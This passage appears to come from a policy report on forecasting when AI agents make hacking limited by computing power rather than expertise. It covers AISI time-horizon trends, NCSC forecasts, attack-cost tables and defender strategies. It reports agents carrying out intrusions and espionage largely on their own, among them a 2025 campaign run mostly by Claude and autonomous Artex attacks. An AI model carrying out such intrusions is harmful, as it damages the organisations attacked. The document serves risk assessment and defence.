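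The evidence about the attackers' own systems has a similar bias. Investigators can examine an Artex installation when its operator leaves it open to the internet. McCarthy and Ramati describe this exposure as part of a trend of poor security among the people who run these tools. Careless operators are probably less skilled than average, so their preference for cheap DeepSeek models may be weak evidence of what an intelligence service uses.

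It is also hard to establish whether AI took part. Artex is unusually easy to recognise because it often labels its own work, but a person who asks a chatbot for help and then types the commands may leave no sign that AI was involved. It is just as easy to blame AI wrongly. In mid-November, disruptions at Microsoft, American banks and the US aviation regulator coincided with the FBI's alert, but Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found that officials had linked none of them to Artex or to AI. Even a victim who is sure something unusual has happened can misjudge who is responsible. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, called in the FBI this summer over an intruder that stole data for several days, and PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) reports that the intruder was neither a human hacker nor a foreign adversary.

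Reports also arrive late. The Commission took 28 days to disclose an attack it had detected in October, and did so only after the press had reported it. Its spokesman said publicity could have weakened its defences. Anthropic took about two months to disclose the 2025 campaign. With delays like these, much of what attackers did in November 2026 won't be public until early 2027, and a count made today will understate attacks in the most recent weeks even if every victim eventually comes forward.

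## Forecasting when the change happens

Attack records run months behind events, so anyone who waits for them will find out long afterwards that computing power has replaced expertise as the limit on hacking. Forecasters have to rely mainly on tests of what models can do. They also have to specify which kinds of attack and attacker they mean, because the change won't reach every kind at once.

### Why there is no single date

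The table shows when evaluators first published a success on four kinds of target.

| Target | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Small, undefended company network (The Last Ones) | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, full exploit with defences on | May 2026 | None by July 2026 |
| Hardened network with no security team (Zero Energy) | December 2026 | No published result |
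| AISI range with a security team | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |

An intelligence service with a restricted model could have taken over a network like The Last Ones about three months before a gang using open models. The open model in the table is Kimi K3, and *Sovereign by necessity?* dates the British and American assessment of it to 23 July. Kimi K3 still couldn't build a full browser exploit, so the gang would have to wait longer for an open model that could.

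An AI's success at hacking can depend as much on the target as on the model. With only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks in AISI's suite, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. In the simulated networks of *AgentCyberRange*, it succeeded in only 31.7% of first attempts. Agents there also repeatedly set off honeypots, decoy services that warn defenders of an intruder.

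For novices on CTF tasks, the change came early, sometime between the chatbots of August 2025 and the coding agent that Sperisen and colleagues tested in 2026.

An AI's first success at a hacking task gives only the earliest possible date for the change. It shows that using tokens can produce a result, but not that an attacker would gain more from doubling its tokens than from doubling its experts.

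### Questions that events can settle

A useful forecasting question needs a measure, a threshold, a deadline and someone to judge the result. Nobody can score a forecast that AI will "industrialise hacking by 2028", because two people could look at the same events and disagree about whether it had come true.

AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a set of forecasts about rapid AI progress, comes close with its "hacking horizon". An AI has a hacking horizon of *T* if it can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a top professional team of five people time *T*. In the forecasts on Cybench, the AI gets ten attempts at each task but must cost no more than the people would.

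That cost condition has become easy to meet. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, five people cost $4,000 for an eight-hour day, about 24 times the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes on Zero Energy. But even when a model is much cheaper than people, it may not be what limits an attacker, so the questions below compare the effects of changing tokens or skill.

| Part of the change | Measure | Threshold |
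|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Serious flaws confirmed in one frozen, well-tested program at two token budgets | Ten times the tokens finds at least twice as many |
| Building exploits | Working browser exploits for newly disclosed flaws, by novices and experts with the same agent | Novices with ten times the tokens build at least as many as experts |
| Crossing a defended network | Attacks that reach their goal before a security team removes the intruder | Agents alone succeed at least as often as human experts, over 40 attacks each |
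| Spread to ordinary attackers | The same tests with open-weight models | An open model meets any of the three thresholds |
| Harm | Nationally significant incidents in the NCSC's annual review | The largest yearly increase the NCSC has recorded |

Each question also needs a deadline, such as the end of 2027. The thresholds are judgement calls, but they aren't trivial to meet. Ten scans of Pillow produced 1.8 times as many findings as one scan, which would narrowly fail the first test even if all the findings were real.

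If nobody runs a test before the deadline, the question should count as unanswered. Otherwise, forecasters who predicted no change would get credit even though nobody had checked.

The answer to the last question would measure harm but not establish its cause. According to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote service. AI agents use these routes too, so AI could cause a sudden rise in incidents without changing how they begin.

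### Extrapolating time horizons

To estimate a model's time horizon, evaluators first find out how long each task takes a skilled person. They then run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. A common curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls.

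Suppose *h* is ten hours and *b* is 1 (both invented). The model would then succeed on 50% of ten-hour tasks, 80% of 2.5-hour tasks, and 10% of 90-hour tasks. An attacker searching offline may accept a 10% chance of success because it can easily try again, while one inside a live network may need 80%. For a task of any given length, *h* must grow 36-fold to raise the chance of success from 10% to 80%. If horizons double every 4.7 months, that takes about two years. The same line of models could therefore become useful for offline work about two years before it became reliable enough for live work of the same length.

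Forecasters then plot the best models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, *D* months. If the trend continues, a horizon of *H* hours becomes *H* × 2^(*m*/*D*) hours after *m* months.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, turns such a trend line into dates by extending METR's trend for software tasks until the horizon reaches a working day of eight hours, a week of 40, a month of 167 or a year of 2,000. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different random selections of the models to get a range of dates. The range reflects uncertainty about which models happen to be in the data, but not about whether the tasks were good ones. The study also tests the method by fitting the trend to older models alone and checking it against later ones, which is useful but can't guarantee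 that the trend will continue.

AISI estimated in November 2025 that time horizons for hacking tasks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. These figures use an 80% success rate and 2.5 million tokens per task. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

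Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, reached a similar result with different tasks. In Peters's *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, its founder describes the study as an extension of METR's method that drew on ten professional security practitioners. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that horizons on 291 tasks have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus measured these horizons at a 50% success rate with a budget of two million tokens. The agreement with AISI somewhat supports the trend at small budgets but is little evidence about larger ones.

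For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend line was about 60% steeper with a token budget of 50 million per task than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. If the trend line behind the 4.7-month estimate were 60% steeper, the doubling time would fall to 2.9 months.

Small differences in doubling time matter a lot because growth compounds. The table below starts from a horizon of 14 hours, AISI's rough estimate for the best models at 50 million tokens.

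| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in a year | Months to a 40-hour horizon | Months to a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months | Lyptus, since 2019 | 2.3-fold | 15 | 70 |
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 2.8-fold | 12 | 57 |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus, since 2024 | 4.3-fold | 9 | 41 |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 5.9-fold | 7 | 34 |
| 2.9 months | AISI's 4.7, made 60% steeper | 17-fold | 4 | 21 |
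| 45 days | Hypothetical | 275-fold | 2 | 11 |

The 40-hour date differs by five months between the two AISI estimates, and the 2,000-hour date differs by nearly two years. If the doubling time were 45 days, it would take less than a year for AI to become capable of a full working year of expert labour, but AISI and Lyptus both found much slower trends.

The forecast also depends on its starting point, which varies with the token budget. AISI put the best models' horizon at about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. That sevenfold difference equals 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at 4.7 months each. Lyptus measured a horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, a difference of about ten months at Lyptus's own doubling time. An attacker who can pay for the larger budget, which costs only tens of dollars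 per attempt, doesn't have to wait for the better model.

### How far the trend can be trusted

AISI says its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. One reason is that the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, with only 2.5 million tokens. A model that could do only 70% of all possible tasks of that length would still have a 12% chance of being able to do all six. Once a model solves every task in the suite, evaluators also can't tell whether its horizon is 15 hours or 1,500.

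The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, too short to check the 14-hour horizon. AISI fitted these horizons with a penalised curve, which avoids extreme estimates when a model hardly ever fails, so the 14-hour figure may depend partly on the strength of the penalty. The newest models in that study came out in April 2026. A 4.7-month doubling would have produced a 40-hour horizon in November, but the suite has no tasks long enough to confirm this.

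The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks, including few of the longest, and relied on estimates for the rest. If the estimates were all double the true times, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. If only the estimates for long tasks were too high, the trend would look steeper than it is.

An earlier study shows how much the method can change the result. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used five existing sets of tasks and found a doubling time of about five months, with a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models. Extending that trend from June 2025 would have given about 18 minutes by February 2026, but Lyptus measured about three hours for models released that month. A line through the two results would give a doubling time of seven weeks, close to the hypothetical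 45 days. However, the two studies used different tasks and methods, and Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, acknowledges that the earlier study allowed only one attempt at each task. Much of the apparent jump probably comes from better measurement, so horizons from different studies should not be joined into a single trend.

None of these suites includes a security team that can remove the intruder, so a longer horizon is more useful for forecasting exploit development than for forecasting espionage inside a ministry's network.

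### The record of official forecasts

The NCSC has published three assessments of AI's effect on hacking since January 2024. They use standard terms that the UK government defines as probability ranges: "unlikely" means roughly 25–35%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%.

The first assessment, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, covered the two years from January 2024. It expected AI to help most with phishing and other deception, while exploit development and movement through networks would continue to rely on human experts. For movement through networks, it expected AI to give skilled groups minimal help and novices none. It judged more advanced uses unlikely before 2025.

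The forecast was right about the timing, since the first detailed case of espionage run largely by an agent dates from September 2025. The order of the stages also looks roughly right, since few of the accounts Anthropic banned had used AI to move through a victim's network. But the spies in the 2025 case left most of the work to Claude, so the forecast underestimated how much of an operation an agent could take over.

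It was also wrong about what attackers would need. The NCSC expected sophisticated uses to require good training data and expertise in AI, and suggested that states might train models on their own collections of malware. The 2025 group used an ordinary commercial coding agent. The NCSC had said that it was assuming no breakthrough in "transformative AI" and that one could change its conclusions. Reasoning models arrived within the year. They may not meet the NCSC's definition, but AISI dates the faster trend from their appearance.

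The NCSC also called it almost certain that AI would increase the volume of attacks, but did not say by how much. It said rising volume, complexity and impact would show that attackers had harnessed AI. That is a poor test, because attacks can increase for other reasons.

In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* gave a more precise forecast, that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely "to 2027" and that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. The attacks that Google and the FBI described in autumn 2026 were highly automated but not obviously advanced. The NCSC assessment doesn't define "advanced", and "to 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of the year, so people could argue either that the forecast was right or that it was wrong.

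The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't. Lower is better. If "unlikely" means 30%, the NCSC's forecast would score 0.49 if such an attack happened within the forecast period and 0.09 if it didn't. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way. One bad score would be weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten, and few official forecasts are precise enough to score, which makes it hard to build a longer record.

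Other predictions in the 2025 assessment describe 2026 well. The NCSC thought it highly likely that AI's most important effect would come through finding and exploiting flaws, and that AI tools would spread to more attackers. It also correctly warned that "technical surprise is likely", but that warning couldn't help anyone predict when the change would happen.

On 22 June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning called *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier models to transform attack and defence and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They set no limit on the number of months and named no event that would prove them right. GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating in September fits the warning about ability. The effect on attacks is harder to judge, because the NCSC reported a "marked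 rise" in AI-assisted attacks without giving figures.

The third assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, appeared in November 2026 and covers the period to 2028. In an annual review published the same month, the NCSC judged it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. It was equally confident that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in their operations by then, Constantin reports. In June, it had judged it only "likely" that attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure systems at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

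The ransomware forecast is the easiest of these to score, but someone would still have to decide whether malware counts as AI-powered if a chatbot only helped write it. The deadline is also unclear. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) interprets it as about two years, which suggests late 2028, but a stricter reader could set it at the start of 2028. If models' horizons double every 4.7 months, they would grow nearly sixfold between those two dates.

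Martin reports that Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, also warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" isn't one of the set phrases, so it has no official probability. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) is worded more carefully. It forecasts that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but not by how much.

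About a month after these forecasts, and at the same time as the Zero Energy results, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. If the step change altered the risk for every organisation, as the NCSC says, an outlook to 2028 may have needed updating within weeks.

### What expert surveys add

Expert surveys have produced fewer dates. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) describes an evaluation of Google's Gemini 1.0 models that found no strong evidence of dangerous capabilities in four areas, including cybersecurity. Experts expected models to cross the evaluation's thresholds between 2025 and 2029. A five-year range is hard to prove wrong, but it does little to help a company plan for the next year.

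*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates, see the others' answers and revise their own. The experts estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm they cause. Nine models of different attacks then relate these changes to AI's scores on hacking tests. To estimate a date, a forecaster needs to combine the models with a trend in test scores, and can later check which of the two was wrong.

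### Where the errors came from

Models have mostly improved faster than forecast. AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time by about two-fifths in three months, and the next two leading models still exceeded the new trend. Models beat Zero Energy sooner than its designers had hoped. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Chinese and Japanese developers, using much cheaper models, narrowed the gap with the American leaders faster than intelligence agencies had expected.

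Trend lines underestimated the pace of progress partly because they included models from a slower period. The Lyptus trend since 2019 gives a doubling time almost twice as long as its trend since 2024. Small token budgets also hid progress. AISI found that no model could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test with AISI's standard limit of 2.5 million would have shown no model close to finishing.

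A different weakness of the NCSC's assessments was the time between them. Eighteen months passed between the second and the third, during which models' horizons would have grown about 14-fold if they doubled every 4.7 months.

More forecasts of harm have been impossible to score than clearly wrong. Attackers need access to a new model and a reason to change methods that already work, so harm can come months or years after a model becomes capable of it. The June warning about the autumn could still prove right, because many attacks from that period haven't yet become public.

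Forecasters could now overcorrect, because several of the surprises came from the same few models, chiefly Mythos Preview and the two Astra models. That makes them weaker evidence of a lasting acceleration than independent surprises would be. Counting from April 2026, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in early 2029 if it doubles every 4.7 months, and in early 2028 if it doubles every 2.9 months. The two trends have already separated, with the slower one implying a horizon of about 46 hours by December 2026 and the faster one about 92. AISI could therefore begin to tell them apart now if it had enough tasks that take an expert between one and three weeks.

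## How threat forecasts would have to change

Most threat assessments start with people. Analysts list the groups that might attack, rate each one's skill and intent, and judge how the ratings will change. The NCSC does this using classified intelligence along with industry, academic and public sources. Its January 2024 assessment, for example, sorted attackers into three classes.

| Class of attacker | Intent | Skill and resources | Expected help from AI with malware and exploits |
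|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | High | Highly skilled in AI and hacking, well funded | Some help possible |
| Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime | High | Skilled in hacking, some limits on resources | Minimal |
| Hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, activists | Opportunistic | Novice skills, few resources | Moderate, from a low base |

This method works well when skill is what limits attackers. Rare skills take years to build, so a group's rating changes slowly, and analysts who know which few groups can build new exploits know where new exploits will come from. The NCSC acknowledged that expertise and money might matter less once better models spread, but it assumed in its ratings that this would not happen by 2025.

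### Which assumptions fail

When hacking is limited by computing power instead of expertise, a group's capability can change quickly. A gang can raise its output in an afternoon by buying more tokens, and it can improve on the day somebody releases a better open-weight model. Forecasters can also no longer estimate the number of dangerous attackers from the number of trained experts.

A single skill rating also becomes misleading. GPT-6 Astra solved all of Irregular's exploitation tasks but only about half of its evasion tasks, so a group that relied on such a model might have excellent exploits and still be easy to catch. Analysts who treat a sophisticated exploit as a sign that a state is behind an attack would be wrong more often.

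Other assumptions still hold. The NCSC (2026) thinks AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want. Hostile states were behind three-quarters of the past year's attacks on critical British infrastructure, according to Computer Weekly, and cheap AI doesn't give a ransomware gang a new reason to sabotage a power station. Gangs also still risk arrest, and those that attack more organisations leave more evidence for the police. But if Schneier is right that training teaches hackers restraint, newcomers without that training could change the mix of motives among capable attackers, even if existing groups' motives stay the same.

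### What a compute-based forecast needs

A forecaster could replace the skill rating with five inputs: how much money attackers have, which AI models they can use, what each attempt costs, how often attempts succeed against each type of target, and how quickly defenders repair flaws.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* assumes rough budgets of up to $1,000 for an amateur's operation, about $10,000 for a group of one to three people, and up to $1 million for a syndicate of about ten. These budgets have to cover all of an operation's expenses, not just tokens.

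Prices are easier to find. AISI's long range runs cost $46 with GLM-5.2, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) gives costs as low as $50 to $100 per attack. Success rates are available for a few simulated networks, but none of AISI's published results includes a security team. The forecaster also has to estimate what share of attackers can use each model, because the best open-weight models are months behind the closed ones.

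The speed of patching affects how many machines are still vulnerable when an attack arrives. Suppose organisations patch half of their remaining unpatched machines every week (an invented rate). An attacker who needs ten days to build an exploit finds 37% of the machines still unpatched, while one who needs a single day finds 91%. If organisations patched half of the remaining machines every day instead, the slower attacker would find 0.1% unpatched and the faster one 50%. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC now wants IT teams to patch within hours.

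### An illustrative calculation

The following example shows how the inputs fit together. It is not an estimate of real crime.

A small, hypothetical criminal group has $10,000. Each intrusion attempt costs $46 in tokens, the price of AISI's runs with GLM-5.2, and one attempt in ten succeeds, as with Kimi K3 on The Last Ones. Defenders stop half of the intrusions that would otherwise succeed, and the group has time to extort money from only 20 victims. The price and the success rate come from different models, and Kimi K3 may cost more. The other figures are invented.

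The agent starts inside the network in AISI's range, so a real group also needs a foothold in each target. The table compares a group whose agents find footholds at no extra cost with one that buys footholds for $200 each, before and after token prices fall tenfold.

| | Free footholds, $46 of tokens | Free footholds, $4.60 of tokens | $200 footholds, $46 of tokens | $200 footholds, $4.60 of tokens |
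|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts the group can afford | 217 | 2,173 | 40 | 48 |
| Networks it could take over if nobody defended them | 22 | 217 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Networks it takes over despite defenders | 11 | 109 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Victims it extorts | 11 | 20 | 2 | 2.4 |

If footholds are free, the fall in token prices lets the group afford ten times as many attempts, but the number of victims less than doubles because the group runs out of time. If footholds cost $200, the group can afford only eight more attempts, because tokens were less than a fifth of the cost before the fall. A forecaster who assumed that incidents would rise tenfold along with affordable attempts would greatly overestimate them in both cases.

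The success rate is the least reliable of the published inputs. One success in ten runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, so the expected number of takeovers from 217 attempts against undefended networks could be anywhere from less than one to nearly a hundred. Another hundred test runs would narrow that range considerably and cost about $4,600 at the same price per run.

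Multiplying the result by the number of criminal groups would introduce another error. A hundred groups with free footholds and cheap tokens could together afford 217,300 attempts, but many would attack the same weak networks, and a victim that has just paid one group may have little money left to pay another.

Official counts leave out still more attempts. In the year to August, the NCSC rated only about one in 23 of the reports it received as nationally significant. Losses can also lag behind attempts. The cyber insurer Resilience reports in *AI is reshaping cyber risk* that the most prominent AI attacks of early 2026 led to no claims from its customers, although AI had made phishing much more effective. Those figures come from one insurer and end before the autumn's rise in attacks.

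### Models that put a price on the harm

The most detailed public attempt to estimate the harm comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that led the work on *Toward Quantitative Modeling*. Its nine models cover scenarios from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. Each has the same basic form:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

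To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers divide it into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the model multiplies their probabilities. If each of five stages had a 60% chance of success (invented figures), the attack would succeed 8% of the time. If AI made one stage certain, that would rise to 13%, and if AI raised all five to 80%, it would rise to 33%. The model's structure therefore supports the third view, that cheap exploits alone change fairly little.

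The researchers estimated each scenario first without useful AI, mostly from data a few years old, and then at two levels of AI ability. The first level matched the best models of late 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench's detection tasks. The second was the ability to solve everything in both tests. Leading models now solve nearly all of Cybench, so for estimates that depend on that test, the second level is probably the better guide to 2026.

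Nine human experts made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, giving a best guess and a range for each number. Getting experts to do this for every scenario would have taken too long, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts for the other scenarios. A simulation then drew random values from the ranges, one expert at a time, to show how uncertain the total was. The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the full method.

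Expected harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for phishing by amateurs. It fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies. Claude attributed the fall to AI tools hindering skilled attackers, but the fall is partly an artefact, because Claude gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so lowered the averages.

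Claude also estimated the scenario given to the human experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. This difference matters because cheap computation would mainly change those quantities. The experts also expected a much larger rise in total harm, in some comparisons more than ten times the rise Claude expected. In none of the nine models was the number of attempts per attacker the largest source of change, and Claude's reasons included the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure. The autumn's Artex attacks, which depended on trying many organisations, suggest that these estimates were too low.

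*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers. It assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't react. The researchers suggest adding a factor for access, which would help distinguish a gang using Kimi K3 from a state using a restricted model.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post about this kind of modelling, argues that the number of attacks may rise sharply once an attack becomes profitable, and that defenders will spend more once their losses grow. Multiplying separate estimates misses both effects unless the experts allow for them when making their estimates. The commenter thinks asking experts directly how much damage they expect would be more informative. That might give a better total, but a forecaster couldn't tell from a single number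 what to change when prices fall or a new open model comes out.

The research institute GovAI has a *Threat Modeling* collection that includes studies of particular dangers, such as global cybercrime losses, computer worms that damage data, and attacks on the US power grid. The grid study considers a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, which would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any grid cyberattack so far. Nobody can forecast such an event by extending a trend in ordinary incidents. Cheaper tokens might multiply ransomware cases while hardly affecting the chance of such a blackout, or one capable group might cause one in a year with few other attacks.

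### Who gains, attackers or defenders?

David Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, because they get clearer feedback and lose less when it makes a mistake. Martin reports him as saying that a board may see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a defensive mistake that does the same. A person therefore has to approve each risky action and answer for it, which slows the defence to human speed. Chismon says nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defence safe enough.

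The Artex attacks in the autumn moved too fast for many security teams, which supports this argument for detection and response. Most sellers of agents for live systems still recommend human approval, which also supports it.

The argument that defenders have an advantage is that they control their own systems. They can search their code for flaws before an attacker does, using the same models, and remove those flaws permanently. In its annual review, which Martin describes, the NCSC says the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they can monitor and change their systems and define normal behaviour. It adds that defenders will benefit only if they invest and use AI in a disciplined way. The NCSC's view is compatible with Chismon's argument, which is about what defenders can do now.

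Mozilla's 271 fixes are good evidence for the defenders' case. The Linux kernel project also patched over a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month this autumn. The British government planned a four-week trial of AI on its own networks, then extended it to live systems, where the AI found hundreds of possible weaknesses, some critical.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) supports the idea that repairs stay effective longer than detection, using a mathematical model of an arms race in which AI improves both attack and defence. In the model, removing a dangerous capability from a system protects it against every later attacker, however good the attacker's AI. Detection loses value as attackers improve, so defenders have to keep working to restore it. The model uses illustrative numbers, not data, so it offers a reason repair could work better than detection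 but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

The same model shows why defenders may waste their advantage. An organisation that prevents an attack also protects the others connected to it but pays the whole cost itself, so it tends to spend too little on security. Shared software makes this worse, because if a thousand banks rely on one AI model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can attack all of them for little more than the cost of attacking one.

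Better repair tools also don't help organisations that leave repairs undone. The NCSC says ordinary good practice could prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. In 2025 it said a divide would almost certainly open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't. A browser maker with hundreds of engineers could become safer in the same year that a hospital running old software becomes much easier to attack. A forecast should give separate figures for organisations that repair quickly and those that repair slowly, because an average would hide the change.

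For now, the evidence suggests that attackers have the advantage over organisations that are slow to patch. By early November, maintainers had not patched most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects. A former head of the NCSC told Computer Weekly that the most worrying development is how many new groups can now get powerful hacking tools, and these groups are most likely to succeed against slow organisations.

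Government money may change the balance. Britain has set aside £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses across its infrastructure and economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of defensive agents. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists hardening systems and improving detection as uses of AI. If Chismon is right, the centre should produce results sooner than Cyber Shield, because Cyber Shield starts with detecting and blocking attacks, where mistakes can do serious harm and success is hard to measure.

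### Indicators to watch

The three views predict different changes in several things that forecasters could track.

| Indicator | If computing power replaces expertise | If better models matter more | If the scarce work lies outside exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New exploits between releases of major models | Rise with attackers' spending | Level off until the next release | May rise, with little effect on harm |
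| Groups using exploits they couldn't have built before | Many more, at every level of skill | More, mainly those with the best models | Few more, since old flaws are enough |
| Time from patch to first attack, for n-days only | Falls for most attackers | Falls first for those with the best models | Changes little |
| Serious incidents compared with attempts | Roughly keep pace | Keep pace only on easy targets | Fall far behind |
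| Criminal prices | Bulk tokens and stolen AI accounts cost more | Access to restricted models costs more | Skilled intruders and money launderers charge more |

Prices in criminal markets could be especially useful because they show what attackers are short of, and they may change before victims report any attacks. But forecasters would need to interpret them carefully, because the price of stolen AI accounts, for example, could rise when providers close accounts faster, even if attackers want no more computation than before.

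Forecasters need a different comparison to judge whether attackers or defenders are gaining. They could track serious incidents at similar organisations, comparing those that install patches within days with those that take months. If repair gives defenders a lasting advantage, incidents should fall in the faster group even as attempts rise. If slow detection and response is the bigger problem, incidents should rise in both groups. Insurers are well placed to run this comparison because they see their customers' losses and can ask how quickly those customers patch.
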